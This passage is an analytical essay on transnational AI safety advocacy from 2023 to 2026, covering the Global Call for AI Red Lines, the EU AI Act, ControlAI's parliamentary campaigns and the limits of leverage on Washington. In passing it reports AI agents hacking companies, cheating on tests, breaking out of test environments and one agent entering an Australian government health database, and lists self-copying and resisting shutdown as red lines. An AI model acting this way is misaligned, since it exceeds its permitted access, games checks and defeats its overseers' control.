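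By then Orlov was in prison. The police had arrested him that February, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The last members of his group disbanded it in 1982. Mikhail Gorbachev's government freed Orlov in October 1986, days before Gorbachev met President Reagan in Reykjavik, as part of a settlement over an American journalist arrested in Moscow.

The first three steps took less than two years, and the fourth took about nine more. Foreign pressure kept Orlov's name on the agenda, but it only partly explains his release, because Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting better relations with Washington.

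### Who was blocked?

Orlov's appeal depended on four conditions: he had no channel at home, people abroad cared about his case, their governments had something Soviet leaders wanted, and those leaders were capable of giving way. AI safety meets these conditions unevenly, and the first fits least well.

In 2023 advocates had access to policymakers in London, Washington and Brussels, the three capitals that mattered most to them. Some advised the British Taskforce, others worked in Senate offices or helped to draft Biden's executive order, and the Commission's president repeated the extinction warning. On a strict reading, no advocate in these places needed the boomerang pattern of seeking foreign allies to press their own government.

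Defenders of the theory could answer that a group can get a hearing from its government and still be blocked. Keck and Sikkink also count groups that reach their government and get nowhere, and no government ordered the pause that the Future of Life Institute had asked for in March. This answer is fair for people who wanted a pause, but it does little to show that advocates of testing and reporting were blocked, because they got a good deal of both within the year. Counting a group as blocked whenever it failed to get everything it asked for would put every disappointed lobbyist in the same category as Orlov.

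*Political Openness and Transnational Activism* (2006), an article on labour activism, questions the boomerang model's premise that activists go abroad only when politics at home is closed to them, although it acknowledges that this is one of the most accepted findings in the research. A year earlier, Sikkink had moved in the same direction by adding insider-outsider coalitions to the theory. These revisions can explain why AI safety advocates worked across borders in 2023, but the pattern they describe is not a boomerang.

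### Washington after 2025

President Trump then revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that he meant to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

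For anyone who wanted binding federal rules, this comes much closer to the blockage the theory describes. The blockage was still far from complete, because an American advocate who failed in the White House could try a state capital, an option Orlov did not have. On 3 September 2026 the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) through the New York State Assembly. They called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and cheating on tests a "warning shot".

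The federal government was also willing to discuss particular dangers. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the UN's busiest week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes a narrow US-China agreement on AI incidents. Washington was therefore more closed to international regulation than to AI safety as a whole. The turn gave advocates who thought the states and Congress were not enough the condition for a boomerang in one area of policy.

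### Allies, and what they could withhold

Finding sympathisers abroad was the easy part. The Center on International Cooperation noted that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Debate of September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. The same week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

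These governments had less to bargain with. Argentina's generals had wanted American aid and finance, and the Soviet Union had wanted the West to recognise borders. Finland and Canada seem to have little, if anything, they could withhold from the United States that would change its AI policy. The EU can set conditions for selling in its market, but this gives it more leverage over the companies than over Washington. The UN Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, can each veto its resolutions.

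On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the Council to hold its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI puts dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise within more people's reach, which would make the subject a matter of international security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The foreign allies had brought the issue to the appropriate forum but had no means of making the US government change its position.

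Pressure from abroad may even make an American president less likely to act. Peter Evans and César Rodríguez-Garavito observed in *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, their 2018 edited volume on how advocacy had changed since Keck and Sikkink's book, that nationalist-populist leaders attack such networks to discredit local groups and justify restricting rights at home. An American group that asked Paris or Brussels to lean on Washington would supply evidence for the charge of a "globalist scheme". Soviet officials made similar accusations against Orlov, but he had no allies in the government to lose. American advocates do, which is probably a reason for them to avoid the boomerang even when a domestic channel closes.

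### Three candidate cases

No case in AI safety appears to complete all four steps. No study has coded these campaigns, so the judgments below are inferences from the record.

| Case | Did their own government block them? | Who pressed whom? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| American groups turning to Brussels or the UN | Partly, after January 2025 | American groups asked international bodies for rules that would cover every country | Partial fit |
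| Groups elsewhere pressing American companies through their own governments | No, since their own governments were possible allies | Governments pressed foreign companies directly | Misfit |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Not its French organisers, and only partly its Californian partner | An international coalition asked all governments for an agreement | Partial fit at most |

American groups come closest to the boomerang pattern. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, based in Washington, followed the contest to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. Its leaders argued in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) that the choice would be critical for how the world governs AI. The Future of Life Institute has staff in Brussels and signed a September 2026 statement urging governments to open international negotiations.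 Both groups are looking abroad for something the White House has refused. But they want a UN able to act on AI everywhere, and there is little sign that either has asked a foreign government to threaten or reward Washington. American groups were also working in Brussels in 2023, before they faced any blockage at home.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The third case is the most ambitious attempt to use an international body. On 22 September 2025, the opening day of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign described red lines as "do-not-cross" limits. Its signatories asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

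The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the campaign. Its partners were The Future Society, an international nonprofit that works on AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. In a discussion of the announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an organiser recalled that some of the team had expected to finish within ten days after the Paris summit of February 2025. The organiser had expected it to take longer, but it took ten times as long as the organiser's own estimate.

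The organisers said they acted because companies were setting their own limits, although the timing would fit the theory that the American turn of 2025 sent advocates abroad. At Seoul, developers had promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, but nothing stopped Meta or Elon Musk's xAI from setting that level too high, or not setting one. A cautious company would then lose ground to a careless one. The organisers were complaining that no government had the authority to make every company comply, which is different from a government refusing to listen.

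They did not tell governments where to draw the lines. They offered examples of two kinds, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats:

- **Uses of AI:** giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and systems that pass for human without disclosing what they are.
- **Behaviour of AI systems:** helping people make weapons of mass destruction, copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation, and continuing to run when people have lost control and need to switch them off.

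The organisers also left out the word "extinction", and said openly that including it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. The loss of "meaningful human control" seemed more concrete to policymakers and comes before most of the worst outcomes. Some readers were disappointed, and one worried that such omissions would keep superintelligence out of respectable debate.

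The choice helped build a coalition. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, and the campaign's site, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, later listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations. They include Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed alongside PauseAI. Armangau's *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* reported that Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who had worked on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, signed too. People who write the law at home fit the boomerang pattern poorly, because they already have influence there. The campaign looks more like Sikkink's insider/outsider coalition, with many insiders.

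### The end-2026 goal

By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments were not close to agreeing on red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* had warned at the launch of an "uphill battle turning words into action."

The organisers' public call asked for a working agreement, but their plan was only to start negotiations by December 2026. They hoped that a group of willing countries would raise the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, and that the UN's new scientific panel would set out which red lines experts could verify. States could then endorse a first set at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and refine it at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a coalition of ministers would launch treaty talks. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, an organisation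 that helps civil society use AI, gave the same sequence in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*.

Governments did not achieve the modest version either. The leaders' call of 22 September 2026, a statement by willing states on testing and oversight, came closest. Two days later CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety, welcomed the call in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) and said that more than 27 leaders supported it. They also reminded governments of the end-2026 goal and asked them to open negotiations "now", which suggests that talks had not begun.

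Two months later, in late November, the date had moved, and Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, he also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways of checking risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

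It is harder to judge whether the campaign influenced anyone. Bengio described it to the Security Council in the week of its launch. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines and told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But "red line" is an ordinary diplomatic phrase, and AI agents had been breaking out of their test environments that summer, so Türk could have made the call without the campaign's influence.

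In 2026 the organisers narrowed their demand to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with less and less human involvement, and asked governments to limit it until it was safe. A reader of the original announcement had already raised the difficulty that companies routinely use AI to write code and help with research. Companies could easily evade a ban on fully automatic improvement by having a person approve whatever the system proposed. The 2026 signatories suggested turning the companies' own limits into a common threshold that outsiders could verify, but did not say where to set it.

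### Three variants, and a better description

Several related concepts drop or change one of the boomerang's premises. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, in *The New Transnational Activism* (2005), describes a wider process he calls externalisation, in which activists take a domestic claim to an international institution or a foreign actor. They may do so because they face repression or because a court or agency abroad might help. Externalisation avoids the objection about 2023, but it fits AI safety badly because it starts from a domestic claim, such as a dispute over a village's land or a worker's pay. AI safety advocates were asking for rules across several countries from early on.

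In an inverted boomerang, an international NGO that cannot change an international policy starts a campaign that brings in local groups. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes these campaigns, which reverse the usual sequence by running from international to local and back to international. The article's main concern is legitimacy. The public tends to assume that a campaign with local members represents local interests and is accountable to local people, but that assumption is less safe if the NGO chose the aims before local groups joined.

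This question arises with the Red Lines campaign, whose supporters include the Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, the Center for Media Research in Nepal and Gambia Participates. Organisations join by filling in a form that endorses a text the organisers have already written, so their support is evidence that they agree with the text, but not much evidence of who set the priorities. The inverted boomerang also fits the campaign in that the deadlock is among governments at the international level. But it does not match the order of events, because the organisers went straight to the UN with former presidents and Nobel laureates and did not rely on local groups to get them in.

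Latin American human rights organisations have used what Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito call a multiple boomerang. When governments across the region were attacking the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, whose report had helped to expose Argentina's junta, groups in several countries simultaneously pressed their own governments to support it in their foreign policy. PauseAI's chapters did something similar before the New Delhi summit, when supporters wrote to their own representatives. This seems a promising model for AI safety because campaigners in each country lobby their government as citizens rather than outsiders. It works less well if the campaign cannot win over the United States and China.

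Venue shopping describes the record best. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the term for advocates' search for the institution most open to their claim, whether a court, committee, ministry or international body. Advocates may leave one venue because it rejected them or because another looks more promising, so the theory can account for London in 2023.

The Red Lines organisers moved quickly among venues. In November 2025, after the September General Assembly, The Future Society helped run a workshop on AI incidents with experts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It then brought more than 140 people from governments, companies and civil society to London for the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) presents these as stages of one effort.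 By the autumn of 2026 the organisers were working at the General Assembly again, and American legislators were passing state measures that they could not pass in Washington.

The drawback of venue shopping as a concept is that it fits almost any campaign, since campaigners go where people will listen, and it does little to explain which campaigns win. It does suggest a problem for the AI safety campaign. The General Assembly is open to campaigners partly because its resolutions bind hardly anyone, so governments risk little by giving them a platform. The bodies that could stop a training run, such as the American government or a company's board, are much harder to access. Advocates who go where they are welcome may collect statements for years without getting closer to a decision.

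### When the target is a company in another country

In Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model, state A both causes the harm and refuses to hear the complaint. For most of the world, the source of harm from frontier AI is a foreign company rather than the government at home. A French citizen who fears an American company's model has a grievance against a firm in California, and the French government may well share it. Campaigners can therefore start by lobbying their own ministers instead of seeking allies abroad. The difficulty comes after the ministers agree, when they have to influence a company subject to another country's laws.

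E-International Relations treats the choice of target as one of several linked decisions, along with whether to work at the local, national or global level, whether to lobby inside institutions or protest outside them, and which partners to work with. In its example of a company as the target, Mayan beekeepers joined local businesses and took a multinational corporation to court in Mexico. They could pursue the case at home because Mexican courts had jurisdiction over the dispute.

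AI companies are harder to reach in this way. A company can train a model in one country and serve users in a hundred others, and a national court that can fine its local office has no right to inspect a data centre abroad. A company can also cause damage in a country where it never intended to do business. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia had a direct complaint against OpenAI but no authority over how it trains or contains its agents.

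A government can still invite the companies to make promises. President Macron did so on 9 November 2026, at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers held in Paris and by video. The Dutch government's copy of the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, so the lists seem to have been changing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

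The declaration's wording shows how much companies can hold back when nobody can compel them. Developers made a real commitment to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. But they promised to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". They accepted no shared limit on risk, and CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. Governments also hedge when they sign human rights treaties, but they cannot usually decline to attend while their main competitors make concessions, as Google and Meta could.

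Campaigners can disagree over whether to accept voluntary commitments. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito recount that in the UN's consultations on business and human rights, one side defended voluntary principles, the other insisted on a binding treaty, and each spent much of its energy attacking the other's approach. The AI campaigners have so far avoided an open quarrel, perhaps because they treat voluntary promises as a basis for later rules. In their 2025 plan, the Red Lines organisers wanted governments to build on the Seoul pledges and enforce them.

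Foreign governments eventually have to deal with Washington to get anything the companies will not volunteer. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, so his government was willing to discuss the subject, but it made no commitment. Americans have the best access to that government because they can vote, sue and testify there. A European campaign against an American company may therefore need American allies to press their own government. This would reverse the boomerang pattern, in which citizens with a grievance rely on foreigners who have the access they lack.

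## Leverage: getting powerful actors to apply the pressure

Foreign governments that agree with a campaign can do little to help it unless they can offer or threaten something. Keck and Sikkink call this leverage and distinguish two kinds. Campaigners gain material leverage when they persuade a powerful actor to link their cause to something the target wants, usually money or trade, though it can be a prestigious office or votes in an international organisation. They gain moral leverage when they expose the target's conduct to people whose good opinion it values. Argentina's generals faced material leverage through the loss of American aid and moral leverage through the Inter-American Commission's report.

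Neither kind of leverage works on every target. Keck and Sikkink argue that a target must be both exposed, meaning somebody can deny it something or shame it, and sensitive, meaning it cares enough to change. Pressure can fail because a government that cares about its reputation has no credible accuser, or because a military government would rather lose its aid than its power.

### How campaigners moved the World Bank

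In the early 1980s the World Bank lent Brazil several hundred million dollars for Polonoroeste, a scheme to pave a highway and settle farmers in the western Amazon. Settlers cleared the forest much faster than planners expected and moved onto indigenous land. Neither the people living there nor their foreign sympathisers had a vote at the Bank.

A few environmental lobbyists in Washington, among them Bruce Rich of the Natural Resources Defense Council, noticed that the World Bank needed money from Congress. Its fund for the poorest countries runs out every few years, and American legislators had to approve the largest contribution. From 1983 the lobbyists supplied congressional committees with evidence and witnesses, including the Brazilian ecologist José Lutzenberger. Their most useful ally was Robert Kasten, a Wisconsin Republican better known as a critic of foreign aid than as an environmentalist,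 who chaired the Senate subcommittee that approved the money. When the Bank sent a dismissive reply to a protest letter from groups in several countries, Kasten took up the complaint himself, and in 1985 the Bank suspended its payments for Polonoroeste. Two years later the Bank's president, Barber Conable, promised more environmental staff and closer review of projects.

Activists pressed a senator, the senator pressed the Bank, and the Bank pressed Brazil, and at each step somebody wanted money that somebody else controlled. The campaign changed the Bank's procedures more than it protected the forest. Deforestation continued in the region, and in 1995 local groups complained to the Bank's Inspection Panel about a second project, meant to repair the damage from the first. The Bank had created the panel in 1993, after a similar campaign over a dam on India's Narmada river, so that people harmed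 by its projects could demand an investigation.

Brown and Fox, in *Transnational civil society coalitions and the World Bank*, conclude from campaigns like these that successful coalitions suit their tactics to the target, widen existing openings in the institution, count partial gains as successes, and leave footholds for later campaigners. Kasten's subcommittee was one such opening, and the Inspection Panel became a foothold. Kasten and the environmentalists wanted different things, but their alliance lasted because both wanted the Bank to answer to Congress.

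### The European market

The closest thing to this kind of leverage in AI safety is the European Union's AI Act, because American companies want to sell in Europe and the EU sets the conditions. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, and developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI by its use. It set strict rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example, but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked legislators to close this gap, arguing that a flaw in a general-purpose model would reappear in every product built on it. ChatGPT made the argument much easier to follow, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that included duties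 for foundation models.

Companies lobbied hard against the EU's proposed rules for general-purpose AI. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, according to documents later obtained by Time magazine. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from firms including Siemens, Airbus and Renault warned that the Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness. The most effective opposition came that November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. France and Germany each had a national company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, was a former French minister for digital affairs.

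AI safety groups, academics such as Bengio, and some associations of smaller businesses lobbied the other way. The smaller firms had a commercial reason to do so, because if the law placed no duties on model developers, the companies that built products on their models would be responsible for defects they could neither see nor fix.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the compute threshold, must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

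The European Parliament brought the duties for general-purpose models into the AI Act negotiations, and the Spanish presidency kept them there. France, Germany, Italy and their companies narrowed them. The AI safety network probably had the most influence on the second tier of duties, which applies to models judged dangerous because of what they can do. That idea came from the network's writing, and few others in Brussels had a reason to propose it. Even without a campaign, ChatGPT would probably have led to some rules for general-purpose models. This division of credit is an inference from the sequence of events.

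The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 after independent experts had drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. The network was well placed here. Bengio chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, and Markus Anderljung, the first-named author of the 2023 paper on frontier regulation, was a vice-chair of another. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security promise to do the following for their most capable models:

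- write a safety framework that says in advance which levels of risk they will accept;
- assess four dangers before release, namely chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators;
- report serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

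Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign is still bound by the duties and has to prove its compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

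The EU AI Act creates material leverage, but only over companies that want to sell in Europe. Once a company has tested a model for Europe, it has little reason to hide the results from customers elsewhere. But companies can also stay out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new group of models from Europe and blamed the regulatory climate. Advocates worried about losing control of AI may be most afraid of models that companies keep for their own staff, and the Act does little about these because its duties mostly depend on a sale or release.

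### Why Britain was receptive in 2023

Britain had nothing comparable to the European market to offer or withhold, but in 2023 its government was looking for a role. It had lost its vote on European technology law when it left the EU, and it had no seat on the Trade and Technology Council, where American and EU officials discussed AI standards. In June that year Sunak told a London technology conference that he wanted his country to be the intellectual and geographical home of global AI safety regulation. A summit offered that role at modest cost, and Britain already had DeepMind and several of the field's research groups.

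Keck and Sikkink expect governments that aspire to join a respected community of nations to be the most susceptible to networks. In their typical case, campaigners embarrass a state, which then improves its conduct to recover its standing. Nobody had shamed Britain over AI. Advocates and company heads instead brought Sunak a subject on which no country had yet taken the lead. This was still moral leverage, but it worked by offering prestige.

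Sunak also had a personal interest in technology, and the companies' own warnings had alarmed him. Both explanations are compatible with the status motive, but that motive explains why he responded with a conference, an institute and a declaration. A government chiefly worried about dangerous models would have wanted power over the companies.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the new Labour prime minister, promised at his party's 2026 conference to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued there that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build one and its copyright law stood in the way. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer who trains a model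 on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) described the gap between Britain's ambition and its law. The British institute that grew out of Sunak's Taskforce depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee early access to models, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The committee listed ten such gaps, including the lack of a power to halt deployment. It also noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain's desire for standing thus made it easy to recruit in 2023, but did little to help it put pressure on developers.

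### ControlAI in Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has tried to pressure British ministers through members of Parliament. Ministers depend on their votes and may find it awkward to lecture other countries on a danger that their own legislators accuse them of neglecting.

The organization began in December 2024 with no contacts among the politicians. About three of its staff wrote to them without an introduction, briefed those who replied, asked them to sign a public statement, and later asked some of them to act in Parliament. The signatories cite the 2023 extinction warning and state that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They call on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI.

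By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and its campaign had 125 signatories, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. That rate would yield only about 80 signatures from 160 meetings with one politician each, so a fair number probably signed by email or before their meeting. More than 10,000 emails from British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list led to perhaps only five to ten signatures, according to the post.

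The post compares the campaign with eight others, chosen to cover a range of methods, sizes and causes. For each, it records how many people signed up, how long the campaign took, how many staff it had, how much it asked of supporters, and what advantages it started with. Two of the eight recruited local councillors or voters, so they are weak evidence about Parliament. The table shows four of the other six, with annual rates calculated from the post's totals. ControlAI's rate for MPs is based on the assumption that 46 of its 93 Westminster supporters sat in the Commons.

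| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ControlAI** | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| **Zero Hour**, for a climate and nature law | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| **People's Pledge**, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| **Friends of the Earth's Big Ask**, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
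| **Net Zero Scrutiny Group**, against climate policies | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 17 | 17 |

In one comparison of campaigns, ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The claim about resources is fair. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and asked MPs only to sign a motion, which commits them to little. The People's Pledge asked for something 61 per cent of the public already wanted, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

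The claim about speed is weaker. Among MPs, who have more power than peers over legislation, ControlAI recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Long campaigns also look slow on this measure, because the most willing politicians sign first. The writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to the Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

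A signature is only a step towards a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's supporters have secured two debates in the House of Lords and, in March 2026, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it.

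On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement through the G20. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Labour had won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so a few dozen MPs from several parties could embarrass ministers but not outvote them.

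Companies, meanwhile, were speaking to ministers directly. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with roughly one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since ControlAI had chosen to focus on Parliament and ministers routinely meet companies as part of their job. The gap still suggests why winning over backbenchers had not yet changed the government's position.

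### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI took the method to Canada, where one employee, Samuel Buteau, did most of the work. He had been a safety scientist at Mila, Bengio's institute. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, 34 of them in February 2026.

The Canadian campaign opened in June 2026 with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists only 13 supporters, but one of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs, who probably account for most of the difference. A party's collective endorsement may carry more weight in a vote than the same number of individual ones, but it is weaker evidence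 that each member found the briefing persuasive.

Canadians signed a stronger text than the British did. It calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, whereas the British text calls for binding regulation. Few of the companies in question are based in Canada, so its legislators could support a ban without giving up much at home, and only an international ban would help them.

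Foreign members of the network also appeared as witnesses. Connor Leahy, who directs ControlAI's American work, testified before the Senate of Canada in April. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) credits the organisation with prompting a series of Canadian hearings, at which people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also testified. Keck and Sikkink would recognise this as an exchange of services, since a small campaign in Ottawa could draw on specialists from Berkeley and London.

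The campaign is perhaps too easy to copy. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which names one supporter, Matthias Mieves, warns of the danger to Germans but then asks Canada to negotiate the treaty. The mistake is trivial, but it shows that the campaign's aims were already written when they arrived in Germany, much as the Red Lines text was when it reached its supporters.

In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee. On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and other progressives presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders urged election candidates to start talking about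 the subject now (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The bill's resemblance to Sobel's is not good evidence that ControlAI was responsible, because Sanders had taken up uncontrolled AI in the spring and escapes by AI agents had since put the subject in the news.

### The Pope

Pope Leo XIV's influence on AI is almost purely moral, because he has no market or parliamentary votes to offer. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope issues, and Catholic schools, charities and bishops' conferences will cite this one for years. The signatories of the Rome Declaration cited it within two months.

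On 30 October, Pope Leo told AI scientists that people must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that many ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

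AI safety groups would agree with much of this. Many have asked for the same institutions, and the Red Lines campaign includes a demand for human control over the use of force. But Leo thinks the main gap is political, whereas technical AI safety researchers think there is a scientific gap too, since even a well-designed international body would need tests that work.

The Pope and AI safety advocates also differ over the status of AI systems. Leo warned that giving these systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Some people in AI safety share that worry, but others think that future systems might be able to suffer and that the question should stay open. The Pope bases his whole argument on the human person, while many AI safety advocates start from the chance that everyone might die, which would persuade them whatever they believed about human nature.

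These differences may make him a more useful ally. Critics of AI safety often attribute its warnings to Silicon Valley's money or to longtermism, and neither explains the encyclical. He is also an American, and about a fifth of American adults are Catholic, including Vice-President J. D. Vance. The White House is therefore more exposed to his criticism than to criticism from Brussels. But it is unclear how much his criticism affects its policy, since four months after the encyclical Trump still told the General Assembly that he rejected global control of AI.

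### Where leverage runs out

The campaigns against Argentina's generals and the World Bank relied on the US government to apply pressure. In AI safety campaigns, the US government is one of the targets, so campaigners cannot ask Congress to withhold money from a distant institution, as Rich did. They have to find another actor that the United States depends on.

A few countries control something the industry cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether to license their export. The Netherlands has also publicly supported controls on frontier AI. In principle, it could make exports conditional on safety rules, but it relies on the United States for its defence, and American pressure led it to restrict sales of these machines to China. Using export licences against Washington would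 probably do the Netherlands more harm than any Dutch government would accept.

Powerful governments can also apply pressure against regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU can fine OpenAI or Google, but it must weigh each fine against the risk of US tariffs on its car exports.

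Moral leverage tends to reach the companies that least need it. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly said they take catastrophic risk seriously, so an accusation of carelessness hurts their standing with staff, customers and regulators. Meta has made fewer such claims, and it stayed out of the European code and the Paris Declaration. If campaigners shame only companies that say they care about safety, rivals may learn to say less about it. Law avoids this problem because it applies to every company, which is one reason advocates went to Brussels.

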